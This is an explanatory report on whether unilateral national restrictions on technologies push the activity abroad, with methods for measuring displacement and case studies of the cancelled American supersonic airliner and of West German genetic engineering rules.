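# National restrictions on civilian technologies and whether the activity moved abroad

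## What displacement is and how it is measured

A unilateral restriction is a limit that one country, or the European Union acting as one market, puts on a technology without agreement from the others that develop it. Since the early 1970s, governments have placed such limits on civilian aircraft, crops, medical research, power stations and computing. Each limit raises the question of whether the world gets less of the technology or the same amount somewhere else.

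Displacement is growth of the restricted activity abroad that would not have happened without the restriction. Most of the difficulty in measuring it is working out what would have happened anyway. Even without a ban, a rising technology would grow abroad and a declining one would shrink at home. The argument over slowing artificial intelligence in one country depends on much the same question.

### Kinds of restriction, and what can move

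The mildest restriction a government can impose is to withdraw its funding. In 1971 the United States Congress ended its subsidy for a supersonic airliner, though building one remained legal. Limits on public research money affect laboratories in a similar way. When the federal government restricted its funding for embryonic stem-cell research in 2001, scientists could still seek private or state money.

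A ban on production stops an activity within a country but does not necessarily stop imports of what it produces. Germany, Italy and Austria gave up nuclear power, and several governments have banned fracking, but these countries can still buy electricity or gas from their neighbours. Slow permitting can have nearly the same effect as a production ban, which was the complaint about German law on genetic engineering. Limits on new data centres and cryptocurrency mining also restrict producers. A ban on use restricts customers, as when a regulator blocks a foreign company's chatbot. Market closure keeps a product out of a country's market wherever it is made. European limits on genetically modified crops have partly had that effect.

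Foreign output can be expected to rise after a production ban, because domestic customers remain and foreign producers gain them as buyers. It should fall after a market closure, which takes those customers away from foreign producers too.

Displacement can take several forms, which need not occur together. Researchers can take jobs abroad. Firms can expand their foreign plants, or foreign competitors can take over production without any firm relocating. Emissions can rise in the countries that take up the work, an effect economists call emissions leakage.

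In *Innovation and Interdependence*, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2024) tracked more than 100,000 genetics researchers through the addresses on their papers to look for regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to a country to come under its looser rules. They compared moves before and after 2012, when the cheap gene-editing method CRISPR appeared and raised the rewards of working in the field. After 2012, countries with stricter rules attracted fewer of the researchers who changed country. Researchers in an unrelated field showed no such shift, which counts against the idea that strict countries had simply become worse places to do science. But the effect was small. They estimate that Germany lost about 31 researchers to countries with looser rules between 2012 and 2019. They also found fewer patent applications and, on weaker evidence, fewer clinical trials in strict countries, but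 this doesn't show whether the missing trials took place abroad or not at all.

### Four outcomes

When a restriction reduces an activity at home or cuts off its usual funding, the activity may move abroad. This can happen without anyone emigrating, because a shortage raises prices and foreign producers expand in response.

A restriction may also lead to domestic substitution, in which another technology replaces the restricted activity inside the country or another source of money pays for it. A country that replaces reactors with wind farms has less nuclear power, but when a private foundation replaces a federal grant, the research continues and little changes except the source of funding.

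A third possibility is that the activity shrinks worldwide. This is most likely when it depended on something only the restricting country supplied, such as a very large budget or market.

Other countries may instead copy the restriction, so that the activity declines abroad as well as at home. Evidence on copying is thin, but one survey experiment bears on it indirectly. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt gave some of 1,075 Americans an invented news story about a scandal over gene-edited babies, set in the United States, Britain or China. The foreign scandals reduced support for public funding of gene-editing research about as much as the American one did. Demand for stricter regulation did not rise, perhaps because it was already high among people who had read no story. A scandal abroad can therefore make people uneasy about a technology at home, but the experiment did not test whether laws follow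 or how people react when a foreign government restricts a technology.

### Two ratios

The displacement ratio puts a number on how much of the activity moved:

displacement ratio = growth abroad caused by the restriction ÷ fall at home caused by the restriction

Climate economists measure displacement the same way. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC (2007), defines carbon leakage as the increase in carbon dioxide emissions outside the countries that act to cut them, divided by the reduction inside those countries. At zero, global emissions fall by the full amount of that reduction. At 100% they don't change, and above 100% they rise.

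Estimates of carbon leakage vary widely with their assumptions. Two of the models that the IPCC reviewed put leakage from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, at about 11%. A third produced estimates from 25% to 130%, because it assumed that goods from different countries were interchangeable and that large producers had a cost advantage. The panel thought the high figures unlikely in practice because energy-intensive industries that can relocate accounted for only 15 to 20% of industrialised countries' emissions, and governments tended to exempt them. That reasoning suits a broad climate policy better than a restriction on a single activity, since that activity may be one that can move abroad.

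The import replacement share answers a different question, namely how far foreign goods filled the gap:

import replacement share = rise in net imports caused by the restriction ÷ lost home output

The import replacement share counts imports regardless of how they were produced. Suppose a country closes reactors that generate 100 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Its net imports rise by 40 terawatt-hours, domestic wind and gas plants supply another 45, and consumers use 15 less. The import replacement share is 40 ÷ 100, or 40%. The neighbours generate 30 of the 40 imported terawatt-hours by burning more coal and the other 10 by running their own reactors for longer. The displacement ratio for nuclear power is therefore 10 ÷ 100, or 10%, and world nuclear generation falls by 90 terawatt-hours.

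Treating the import figure as displacement would overstate the movement of nuclear power by a factor of four, and the displacement ratio alone leaves out the coal. The carbon leakage formula also helps little here, because it divides by the fall in home emissions. Reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide, so closing them produces no such fall, and home emissions rise if gas plants fill part of the gap. It makes more sense to add up the tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted at home and abroad.

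Researchers have often measured imports without examining production abroad. *Pollution Havens* (2022) lists four studies that found stricter American environmental rules raised net imports, and notes that none of them considered changes in foreign production or pollution. Hanna (2010), by contrast, found in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* that American clean-air rules led the multinational firms they covered to raise their foreign output by 9% and their foreign assets by 5.3%. This is good evidence that some displacement occurred, but it doesn't give a displacement ratio, because 9% of a firm's foreign output might be large or small compared with the output the firm lost at home under the same rules.

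Estimates of displacement can depend heavily on which changes abroad are counted as caused by the restriction. Vietnam restricted logging, its forests grew back, and it imported more wood. Meyfroidt and Lambin (2009), in *Forest transition in Vietnam and displacement of deforestation abroad*, estimated that wood extraction equal to about 39% of the regrowth between 1987 and 2006 had shifted to other countries. They attributed only 58% of that shift to the restrictions, equal to about 23% of the regrowth, and the rest to growing consumption and exports. Pendrill (2019) objects that studies of this type trace imports without establishing that they caused more deforestation in the countries that supplied them, so even the 23% may not be displacement in the strict sense.

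### What would have happened anyway

Both ratios need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the restriction. *Leakage effect*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES, includes one in its definition of leakage, which counts reductions relative to a baseline. Comparing the year before a restriction with the year after treats the past as the baseline, which is unreliable when the technology is changing quickly.

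In an invented example, countries A, B and C start with the same amount of research in a growing field. Country A then restricts that research. Some of its scientists leave for neighbouring country B, and none go to distant country C.

| Country | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (restricts) | 200 | 180 | −20 |
| B (receives scientists from A) | 200 | 250 | +50 |
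| C (unaffected) | 200 | 230 | +30 |

The field was growing regardless of the restriction, and C gives an idea of how fast. Without the restriction, A and B would presumably each have reached 230 papers. A therefore lost 50 papers and B gained 20, so the displacement ratio is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. A simple before-and-after comparison, in which A loses 20 papers and B gains 50, gives a ratio of 250%, which is badly wrong because it ignores the field's growth.

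The calculation with C is a difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a restricted group with the change in a similar unrestricted group. For A it gives −20 − 30 = −50. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the answer is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount on average without the policy. This is the parallel trends assumption, and nobody can observe whether it is true. Researchers usually check that the groups moved together before the policy, but *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020) warns that this does not guarantee parallel trends afterward. The assumption is especially doubtful here because countries don't restrict technologies at random, and a government may well close an industry that was already losing money or public support.

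Timing can also distort the comparison. Baker and colleagues note that if people react to the announcement of a policy, its effect begins then. Parliaments can debate a ban for years, and a firm that expects one may stop investing long before the vote. A "before" figure from the last year of the debate would already include part of the ban's effect.

Displacement also distorts the estimate if the comparison country is the one that gained the activity. Comparing A with B would have given −20 − 50 = −70, which overstates A's loss by the 20 papers that moved. *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts 2021) shows that, in general, when a policy spills over onto the comparison group, the method subtracts the spillover from the estimated effect, biasing the estimate in the opposite direction. The paper proposes separating out the places close enough to be affected by the policy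 and using more distant ones for comparison. This works when spillovers are local, but if a technology has a world market, there may be no unaffected country like C to use for comparison.

*The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation* (Curtis, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large the error can be. It studies the American Clean Air Act, which from the early 1970s put heavier requirements on factories in the more polluted counties. Over about twenty years, employment at the regulated plants fell by 26% relative to unregulated ones. Using a model of trade between regions, Curtis and colleagues estimate that only about 60% of this gap was decline in the regulated places. They attribute the other 40% to growth elsewhere, partly because firms with several plants shifted work to the unregulated ones. These are shares of a gap between two rates of change, so dividing 40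 by 60 gives a displacement ratio only if the two areas are the same size. Curtis and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be an upper limit for movement between countries, since production probably moves more easily within a country than across borders. They also caution against short studies, because the shift inside firms took many years.

### What firms say about why they moved

Journalists and legislators quote firms' reasons for leaving a country or building in another one, but these statements are unreliable evidence of displacement. A firm gains by appearing readier to leave than it is, because a government that believes the threat will offer more.

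South Carolina raised its offer to the carmaker BMW from $35 million to $150 million after Nebraska made a competing bid, but according to BMW's internal documents, which later came to light, Nebraska was never a contender (Jensen 2017, *Exit Options in Firm-Government Negotiations*). Jensen also examined a Texas programme that cut property taxes for large investors, partly to win projects that might otherwise go to another state or country. He concluded that only 15% of the participating firms would have invested in another state without the tax cut. Bartik (2018), in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 such estimates from 30 studies and estimated that incentives typically change the decisions of between 2 and 25% of firms. He thinks many of the studies overestimate this share.

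These figures concern tax breaks, and a ban can harm a firm much more than a tax bill, so the percentages don't carry over to restricted technologies, though firms have the same motive to exaggerate. Even an honest firm may be unable to say which reason was decisive if wages, customers and rules all favored moving abroad. A firm's actions before it had anyone to persuade are better evidence than its stated reasons. In Texas, Jensen found that the state's own reports certifying the tax cut often contained signs that the company had already settled on its site.

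## The American supersonic airliner, Concorde and the Tu-144

In March 1971 the United States Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, while Britain, France and the Soviet Union kept building theirs. Supporters of the American aircraft had warned that foreign manufacturers would take its market. The foreign aircraft were already making test flights, so within a few years it was clear which airlines had bought them.

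### The American programme

Military jets could fly faster than sound by the early 1950s, and many people in aviation expected airliners to follow. In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build a supersonic airliner together, called Concorde. On 4 June 1963 the airline Pan Am disclosed that it had taken options on six Concordes. The next day President John F. Kennedy announced that the government would help to build a larger and faster American aircraft, the supersonic transport or SST. Bugos (1976), in *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971*, thought that without foreign competition the United States could have hesitated for some time. Fear of losing an industry to other countries was a reason for starting the programme, and years later it was also used as an argument against cancelling it.

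No manufacturer would pay for the aircraft on its own. Kennedy limited the government's contribution to $750 million and expected the companies to bear a quarter of the cost, but they objected, and their share later fell to a tenth. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a history of the political fight over the programme, Kennedy's proposal relied on market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had found no economic justification for a supersonic airliner.

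The Federal Aviation Agency, later Administration (FAA), ran the programme, and at the end of 1966 it chose Boeing to build the airframe. Narrow, swept-back wings work best at supersonic speed but give too little lift for take-off and landing. Boeing therefore proposed wings that would swing out at low speeds and fold back at high ones. The swing mechanism was too heavy, so in October 1968 the company switched to a fixed wing. The redesigned aircraft would have weighed about 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target.

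A heavier aircraft makes a stronger sonic boom, the thunder-like noise people hear when a supersonic aircraft's shock wave reaches the ground. The boom follows the aircraft as long as it flies faster than sound, across a strip tens of miles wide. Engineers measure it as a sudden rise in air pressure. Kennedy's proposal had set a limit of 1.5 pounds per square foot at cruising speed, and the new design would have produced about 2.

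President Richard Nixon ordered two reviews of the American supersonic airliner when he took office in 1969. Both were unfavourable. A panel of outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin carried out one of them and recommended ending the contracts. Nixon went ahead with the airliner anyway, saying that he wanted the country to keep its lead in air transport.

Congress approved that year's money by a wide margin, but the House passed the next request by only four votes, and the Senate rejected it in December 1970. A compromise paid for work until the end of March. On 18 March 1971 the House voted against any more money in a roll-call vote of 215 to 204, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* recorded. Six days later the Senate refused by 51 to 46 to restore the funds. Some recent accounts wrongly give this margin as one vote. In May the House voted to revive the project,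 but Boeing's chairman then said that restarting would cost another $500 million to $1 billion, and the Senate rejected the revival by 58 to 37.

NZPA-Reuter reported that the government had spent $864 million by then and that the official in charge expected the total to reach $1.1 billion, including the cost of ending the contracts. Nobody offered to take over the funding.

### The arguments in 1971

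Supporters said that the SST would create as many as 50,000 jobs, and that without it airlines would spend a fortune overseas. Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder* said that American airlines might have to buy Concordes or the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144. Najeeb Halaby, who had led the FAA under Kennedy and by then headed Pan Am, said that no airline would want to watch the Tupolevs go by. Nixon said that the country might lose the skills of thousands of workers.

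The warning that airlines would buy foreign supersonic aircraft assumed that they still wanted such aircraft. Twenty-six airlines had reserved 122 American SSTs, but reservations made in the 1960s were poor evidence of what airlines would buy in the 1970s. *Time* reported that many airline executives wanted every supersonic airliner abandoned or delayed for some years. The airlines were short of capital and had trouble filling the aircraft they already owned.

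Opponents attacked the economics first. Each SST would cost at least $40 million, compared with $28 million for a Concorde, and would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a Boeing 747. Economists as politically different as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith published statements against the project.

The noise objections rested partly on a 1964 experiment in which the FAA exposed Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months, at an average pressure of 1.3 pounds per square foot. Of the residents polled at the end, 73% felt they could learn to tolerate the booms, but more than 15,000 people complained and almost 5,000 filed claims for damage such as broken glass and plaster. The SST's booms would have been stronger. Its engine noise was also a problem. Garwin told Congress that one SST taking off would be as loud as 50 jumbo jets that met the noise rules for ordinary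 aircraft.

Russell Train, chairman of the US Council on Environmental Quality, testified in 1970 that a fleet of 500 SSTs and Concordes might over the years raise the water content of the upper atmosphere by 50 to 100%. He said this could warm the Earth's surface and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet radiation. Later research suggested that water vapour mattered less than Train had feared and that nitrogen oxides from the engines might matter more.

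Historians disagree about which objection decided the vote. Bell (1974), in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress and concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental case would have been enough alone. Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* holds that the final debates were almost entirely about whether the aircraft made economic sense. Bell relied partly on politicians' recollections of their own motives, which may flatter them. Still, both accounts could be right, since members could easily have argued about money in the chamber while worrying about voters' letters on noise.

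### Who bought the foreign aircraft

No American airline bought a Concorde or a Tu-144. At the peak, airlines held options on more than 100 Concordes, and the British manufacturer forecast sales of 200 to 250. The American airlines Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, and nearly all the others followed. Only the state airlines of Britain and France took Concordes, at prices far below what they cost to make. The factories built 20, including prototypes and test aircraft, and 14 entered airline service.

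By the time passenger flights began in 1976, the oil crisis had raised the price of fuel and the 747 had made ordinary Atlantic flights cheaper. A Concorde cost about twice as much as a 747 to buy and to operate, and it carried about a quarter as many passengers. British Airways and Air France both lost money on it in nearly all of the first five years. British Airways had expected to fly each aircraft for 7.5 hours a day but flew it for only 2.6. Only the London to New York route made a profit.

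In 1979, the British and French governments stopped trying to sell Concorde. British Airways later made a profit on it, excluding the cost of developing and buying the aircraft, by dropping Concorde's other regular routes and raising fares. An Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, and the fleet was grounded until late 2001, by which time the September 11 attacks had reduced demand for air travel. Both airlines retired Concorde in 2003.

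The Tu-144 did worse than Concorde. It first flew in December 1968, before Concorde, but its early version had a range of only about 1,600 miles. The cabin was so loud that passengers passed notes to each other. One Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973. The Soviet airline Aeroflot carried passengers on a single route, between Moscow and Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan, for about seven months from November 1977. The programme ended in 1983, and an Aeroflot director later said that the aircraft had become too expensive to run. No airline outside the Soviet Union flew it.

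The displacement ratio for aircraft production was therefore about zero. Concorde and the Tu-144 went into production after the American vote, but both projects dated from the early 1960s and both aircraft had already flown. Britain wanted to withdraw from Concorde as the cost rose to about five times the first estimate, but it stayed because the 1962 treaty had no exit clause and France would not stop. None of this depended on what Congress did. The import replacement share was also zero, because American airlines kept flying subsonic aircraft, most of them American.

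One report suggested that the project itself might move abroad. Just after the Senate vote, an American television network said that Japanese industry had offered $1 billion for it. Officials in Tokyo denied this, and no Japanese supersonic airliner followed.

### The lost jobs

The prediction about jobs is harder to judge because the cancellation came during a slump. HistoryLink, an encyclopedia of Washington State history, attributes 7,500 Boeing layoffs to the end of the programme. Invention & Technology puts total layoffs across the country at about 13,000, including about 1,600 at the engine maker General Electric and others at subcontractors.

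Most of Boeing's job losses in this period would have happened without the SST's cancellation. The company booked no new airline orders in 1970, before Congress had cancelled anything. By Invention & Technology's count, it laid off 66,000 people in 1969 and 1970 and another 22,000 in 1971, so the 7,500 jobs lost with the SST would be about 9% of the total. HistoryLink dates the decline differently, with 60,000 jobs lost in the year after the Senate first voted against the SST in December 1970, and attributes the losses to a sudden drop in airline and military orders. On those figures, the SST accounts for about an eighth of the losses. Unemployment in Seattle reached 17%, and people there understandably connected it with the vote.

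Even the 7,500 jobs might not have lasted. Congress was paying for two prototypes, which Boeing expected to finish testing by the end of 1973. Further work depended on the aircraft going into production, and the supporters' forecast of 50,000 jobs assumed that it would succeed commercially. But after the government tightened its noise requirements in late 1969, Boeing told officials that it no longer planned to produce the aircraft.

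### Landing rights and the ban over land

Later American rules restricted foreign aircraft, which the 1971 vote had not done. In 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. It set a speed limit because researchers could not yet identify an acceptable level of boom, according to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). In 1978 the agency also prohibited aircraft flying to or from American airports from causing booms offshore that reached the country.

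The 1973 rule banned supersonic flights over the United States, which also closed part of the market to manufacturers. Concorde could still cross the Atlantic at full speed and land in New York, but no airline could use it for a fast flight from New York to Los Angeles, and it was very inefficient below the speed of sound. A Boeing SST would have had the same problem, so the restriction gave foreign manufacturers no advantage and took away some of their potential customers. A large importer can influence foreign producers this way without any authority over them, as happened later with genetically modified crops.

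Landing rights caused more trouble. *Supersonic flight*, a New Zealand newspaper editorial from March 1971, predicted that Americans were unlikely to let a foreign supersonic aircraft land after giving up their own partly for environmental reasons. The prediction was too strong, but protests delayed Concorde's American service, and New York's airports at first refused to accept it. Flights to New York began only in November 1977, so the airlines went almost two years after Concorde's first passenger service without the one route that would make money. The 1978 rules exempted Concordes that had flown before 1980 from airport noise limits, but any built later would have had to meet them.

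The number of sales lost to these rules is hard to estimate. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options before the oil crisis, which suggests that it was not decisive. They also did so before the overland ban took effect, but they may have been anticipating it, because Nixon's transport secretary had promised more than three years earlier, in 1969, that the American SST would not fly supersonically over the country. Concorde's record over the oceans is a better indication, because the overland ban did not apply there and nearly every route still lost money.

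The ban might have been harder to impose if Boeing had still had an aircraft to sell. With the American project gone, no domestic manufacturer stood to lose from it. Until at least 1968 the FAA based many of its market forecasts on supersonic flight over land, and some of Nixon's officials seem to have expected the government to allow it eventually. However, the government had made its promise while it was still paying for the SST, and the Oklahoma City results would have been just as much of a problem for an American aircraft.

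The Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, an American group that the physicist William Shurcliff ran largely from his home, also provided about a third of the support for the campaign against Concorde in Britain. The British and French governments continued with Concorde regardless.

### American research after the cancellation

Supersonic research continued in the United States after the loss of the SST in 1971. NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, ran a programme on supersonic cruising flight from that year until 1981, and several manufacturers contributed more staff and money than their contracts required. In *Supersonic Cruise Technology*, a history published by NASA, McLean (1985) judged that this work had brought a competitive and environmentally acceptable airliner close, but acknowledged that no focused American effort remained after 1981. The researchers had kept working at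 home on a different federal budget rather than moving abroad, and the work ended when that funding ended.

NASA tried again in the 1990s, when Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and the main American engine makers joined a programme to develop the technology for a 300-seat airliner that would fly at 2.4 times the speed of sound. They planned for routes over water, so the project did not depend on lifting the overland ban. According to Air & Space's *Why We Don't Have an SST*, Boeing then produced a study showing that the aircraft would have to be as quiet and economical as the best subsonic ones, which was impossible. By then Boeing had agreed to buy McDonnell Douglas, the more enthusiastic partner, and NASA closed the programme in 1999 because it had no company to work with.

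### Restraint or commercial failure

The losses on Concorde were reason enough for Europeans to stop after one model, and it's hard to see what the American decision to give up its own aircraft adds to that explanation. One reading of this history is nevertheless that the decision helped to end supersonic travel. The United States had the world's largest aviation industry and a large share of the passengers, and it closed its interior to supersonic flight soon afterwards. Its withdrawal may also have weakened the rivalry that kept governments paying. According to Bugos, the Americans paced their programme by Concorde's progress. When Britain cancelled a supersonic military aircraft in 1965 that was to have supported Concorde, American officials felt that they could slow down. If Europeans watched the Americans in the same way, the 1971 vote made it easier for them to stop.

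There is stronger evidence that the technology was failing anyway. In 1969, two years before the vote, one of Nixon's review panels thought Concorde's viability was very much in doubt because of its noise and operating costs. The Soviet Union had enormous distances to cover, no American rules over its territory and no need to make a profit, yet it gave up Tu-144 passenger flights within a year. The Tu-144 was a poor aircraft, so its failure doesn't prove that a better one would have failed over land. But Concorde was much better, and it could not cover its costs even on busy ocean routes.

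Boeing's own behaviour also suggests that the SST was a poor investment. The company paid for the whole development of the 747 but objected to paying even a quarter of the cost of the SST. Halaby, who had promoted the SST in government and then warned about the Tupolevs, later said that an American SST would have been a financial disaster for the manufacturer, the government and the airlines. Because he had reason to defend the project, his judgment is more believable than most made afterwards. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn't airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* describes the Boeing aircraft as a worse prospect than Concorde, but Boom is developing its own supersonic airliner and gains by blaming the old designs.

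On this evidence, the SST would probably have failed even if Congress had kept funding it. Congress prevented two prototypes and perhaps a small subsidised fleet like Concorde's, but very probably not the 500 aircraft in the opponents' calculations. Its decision left the world with fewer supersonic aircraft, but the main reason there were so few was that hardly anyone wanted to buy them.

The overland ban may have mattered more for later designs. Because it limited speed rather than noise, a company that built a quiet supersonic aircraft still could not fly passengers over the United States at supersonic speed. This must have discouraged some investment, but how much is uncertain, because research in the 1990s suggested that softening the boom would make an airliner uneconomical anyway.

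### The overland rule in 2026

President Donald Trump ordered the FAA in June 2025 to repeal the ban, and the agency published its proposal on 2 July 2026. Under the proposal, aircraft could fly faster than sound over land if the boom at the surface did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. That is about a twelfth of the average boom in the Oklahoma City tests and less than a tenth of what Boeing's SST would have produced while cruising, so an aircraft like the SST would still be barred from supersonic flight over land. Aerospace America notes that the standard is based on pressure rather than loudness or annoyance.

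Operators would have to show the FAA by measurement, modelling or some other method that they could stay within the limit. They would then no longer need permission for each flight. The first flights would probably rely more on flying technique than on new aircraft designs. When an aircraft flies at high altitude and only slightly faster than sound, its shock waves can bend upward in the warmer air below and never reach the ground. An aircraft flying this way would be faster than today's airliners but much slower than Concorde.

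NASA is testing a different approach with the X-59, an experimental aircraft whose shape is meant to reduce the boom to a quiet thump. *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (Daleo, 2026) names Boom Supersonic among the companies that would benefit from the proposal. Boom still faces some of Concorde's problems, including high fuel consumption and a small market over which to spread development costs. None of the three large jet-engine makers agreed to build an engine for it. No supersonic airliner is in commercial service anywhere.

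Public comments on the proposal closed on 17 August 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that month that Congress was also considering a supersonic aviation bill. The FAA has until 6 June 2027 to complete the noise standards. It must also write a second rule covering noise at take-off and landing, which comes from the engines, so flying slowly enough to avoid a sonic boom does not reduce it.

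## German genetic engineering rules and drug research in the United States

Supersonic airliners found hardly any buyers, but genetic engineering was a growing business in the 1980s, and firms in several countries were ready to expand. West German authorities delayed permits for factories, a court stopped work on one of them, and in 1990 parliament passed a strict genetic engineering law. In the same years, several large German chemical companies opened biotechnology laboratories in the United States, and the restrictions at home appeared to be the reason.

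### The insulin plant in Frankfurt

To make human insulin in bacteria, scientists insert the human insulin gene into *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, and grow the altered cells in large tanks, where the bacteria produce a precursor called proinsulin. Workers then extract the proinsulin and convert it into insulin.

American scientists first made human insulin with genetically engineered bacteria in 1978, and the American drug regulator approved the product in 1982. Hoechst, a chemical and drug company in Frankfurt that already sold insulin, expected to be in full-scale production by the mid-1980s, according to Williams's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire In Germany*. It sought permits for a plant in three stages, to grow the bacteria, extract the proinsulin and finish the insulin. The project would cost about $40 million.

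Opponents of genetic engineering feared that engineered bacteria would escape, and they compared the technology to nuclear power. Some also saw it as a revival of Nazi eugenics. The Green Party, which entered the federal parliament in 1983, took up the cause. Frankfurt already had protesters with experience from campaigns against nuclear plants and an airport extension. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) describes how activists gave residents ready-made objection forms to sign and file.

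In 1985 the Greens joined the government of the state of Hesse, which includes Frankfurt, and their leader Joschka Fischer became its environment minister. His ministry revoked and blocked Hoechst's permits, and a later state government restored them. The regional authority also approved the second stage. After several hundred people objected, it suspended the permit so that it could study a 20-page document from an environmental group. Hoechst's chairman, Wolfgang Hilger, called this "terrifying" and "ridiculous". The nearly finished plant stood idle from 1987.

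From September 1988 a federal regulation required public participation before any genetic engineering plant could get a permit. Three applications had been made under this rule, according to *Beherrschbarkeit der Umwelt- und Gesundheitsgefahren gentechnischer Produktionsanlagen, Laboratorien und gentechnisch hergestellter Produkte* (Hensel, Garbe and Rust, 1990), a question to the government from Green members of parliament. All three had stalled because objectors convinced the authorities that the companies' safety documents were inadequate. The Greens regarded this as proof that the hearings worked. The companies saw the hearings as a cause of delay, and the federal government agreed that they tended to lengthen the process.

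In November 1989 Hesse's highest administrative court ordered Hoechst to stop building its gene technology plant. It ruled that nobody could build or operate such a plant until parliament specifically allowed the use of gene technology (Los Angeles Times, *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*). In a reply to the Greens, the federal government said it found the constitutional reasoning unconvincing but agreed that the country needed a binding law, which it had already drafted (Deutscher Bundestag, 1990).

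Parliament passed the Genetic Engineering Act in June 1990. *Splicing genes, splitting society* (Gill 1995) explains that all work with genetically modified organisms now required official notification or consent, along with corresponding safety measures. The Act was also a relief for Hoechst, because it supplied the legal basis that the court had found missing, and many activists thought they had lost.

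Parliament loosened the Act in 1993, after an industry campaign that linked the Act to lost investment and jobs. The revision relaxed approval and control for small laboratories and abolished the oral hearing for field trials. In June 1994, after an application process of more than two years, Hoechst received approval to build and operate its insulin plant, by then a $66.8 million project (The Pharma Letter's *Hoechst Go-Ahead for Gentech Plant* (1994)). The company used its Frankfurt facilities only for demonstration until at least the mid-1990s. Commercial production therefore started about ten years or more later than Hoechst had planned.

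Foreign companies still sold several genetically engineered drugs in Germany during the protests, and Weber and colleagues found that customers did not object. Because the restriction limited production in Germany but not sales, it should have raised output abroad. The size of the increase is uncertain because Hoechst could keep selling its older kinds of insulin.

### The laboratories in America

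BASF, a chemical company based in Ludwigshafen, made the best-documented move. It decided in 1988 to build a biotechnology laboratory in the United States and signed a contract for a site in Worcester, Massachusetts, in February 1989. Construction began in November 1990. The first announced cost was $45 million, but the project manager later expected to spend $84 million on construction, and Bain's *New Biotech Lab To Give BASF U.S. Presence* described it as a $100 million facility. About 230 people would work there on drugs for cancer and immune disorders.

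Peter Moesta, who directed the venture, explained the decision at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Leff's report in the trade publication BioWorld. He said that "the nasty situation" in public opinion had pushed BASF out of Germany, and he complained that the 1990 Act severely restricted research. But BASF made its decision two years before the Act, so the law could have influenced that decision only if the company expected it. Moesta was also speaking while German politicians were discussing whether to loosen the rules, so a company had something to gain by blaming the rules.

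His account of the search is more convincing than his complaint. BASF first thought of Strasbourg, just across the French border, and then considered the Netherlands and Japan. A company that mainly wanted American science is unlikely to have started with Strasbourg. After settling on the eastern United States, BASF scored regions there on six factors, giving the most weight to regulation and the next most to science. It chose greater Boston for its basic research.

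The Worcester laboratory was an addition to BASF's research, and there is no sign that the company closed anything in Germany to open it. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* reported that most of the staff would be new American hires and that the laboratory would complement BASF's biotechnology research in Ludwigshafen. It still counts as displacement if BASF would otherwise have built the laboratory in Germany. Moesta's account suggests that it would have, but cannot prove it.

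Bayer announced laboratories in West Haven, Connecticut, and Berkeley, California. It set up production in Berkeley in 1988, during delays to its Wuppertal plant for a genetically engineered protein to treat haemophilia. Of the American projects, Berkeley looks most like a replacement for production planned in Germany. It is less clear whether the West Haven laboratory replaced German research, since Bayer could have wanted research in both countries.

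There is less evidence on Henkel, another chemical company. Bain called Santa Rosa, California, Henkel's new biotechnology home and included the company in an "exodus" of West German firms. That wording suggests that Henkel moved existing work there, but it could equally describe opening a new American base.

Hoechst's board decided in 1988 to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany, to avoid delays and bad publicity. The company invested first in France and Belgium, through a subsidiary it already owned. It also concentrated research in its American subsidiary and its German subsidiary Behringwerke. Schering, a Berlin drug company, bought two American biotechnology firms in 1990. When it wanted to start making the multiple sclerosis drug Betaseron in 1995, however, it moved the work away from Berlin but kept it in Germany, using another company's plant in the politically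 stable state of Baden-Württemberg.

### How the protests affected companies

Weber and colleagues tried to explain why some German drug companies kept investing at home and others did not. They compared six companies that accounted for about 80% of the research-intensive part of the industry between 1980 and 1990. Their evidence includes 295 newspaper articles, company documents and 18 interviews with executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists. They ended the study period in 1990 to separate the effect of the protests from that of the new law.

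Executives rejected the activists' arguments, and the protests did not disrupt sales or existing operations. But they did affect ordinary investment decisions. One executive's rule of thumb was that overspending on a new drug's development by 50% cuts its total return by 10%, while launching a year late cuts it by 30%. Boehringer Mannheim needed only a few months to get approval for an expansion in Bavaria, where conservatives governed securely. Hoechst waited at least four years in Frankfurt, a delay that by this rule could easily ruin an otherwise sound project.

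The protests also weakened biotechnology's advocates inside the companies. Some scientists did not tell their children what they worked on, because teachers would criticise them. Executives from the chemical divisions, who competed with the drug divisions for money, could cite public hostility as a further reason to spend it elsewhere. Soon after Hilger took charge of Hoechst in 1985, for example, the company made a very large acquisition in ceramics. Such spending diverted money from biotechnology without creating any abroad, so counting only the American laboratories would misrepresent where the lost German investment went.

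| Company | Local protest | Board members with a medical, pharmaceutical or biochemical background, 1985–89 | Success with genetically engineered drugs by 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoechst | Strong | 17% | Lower |
| Bayer | Strong | 9% | Lower |
| BASF | Moderate | 8% | Lower |
| Schering | Strong | 32% | Higher |
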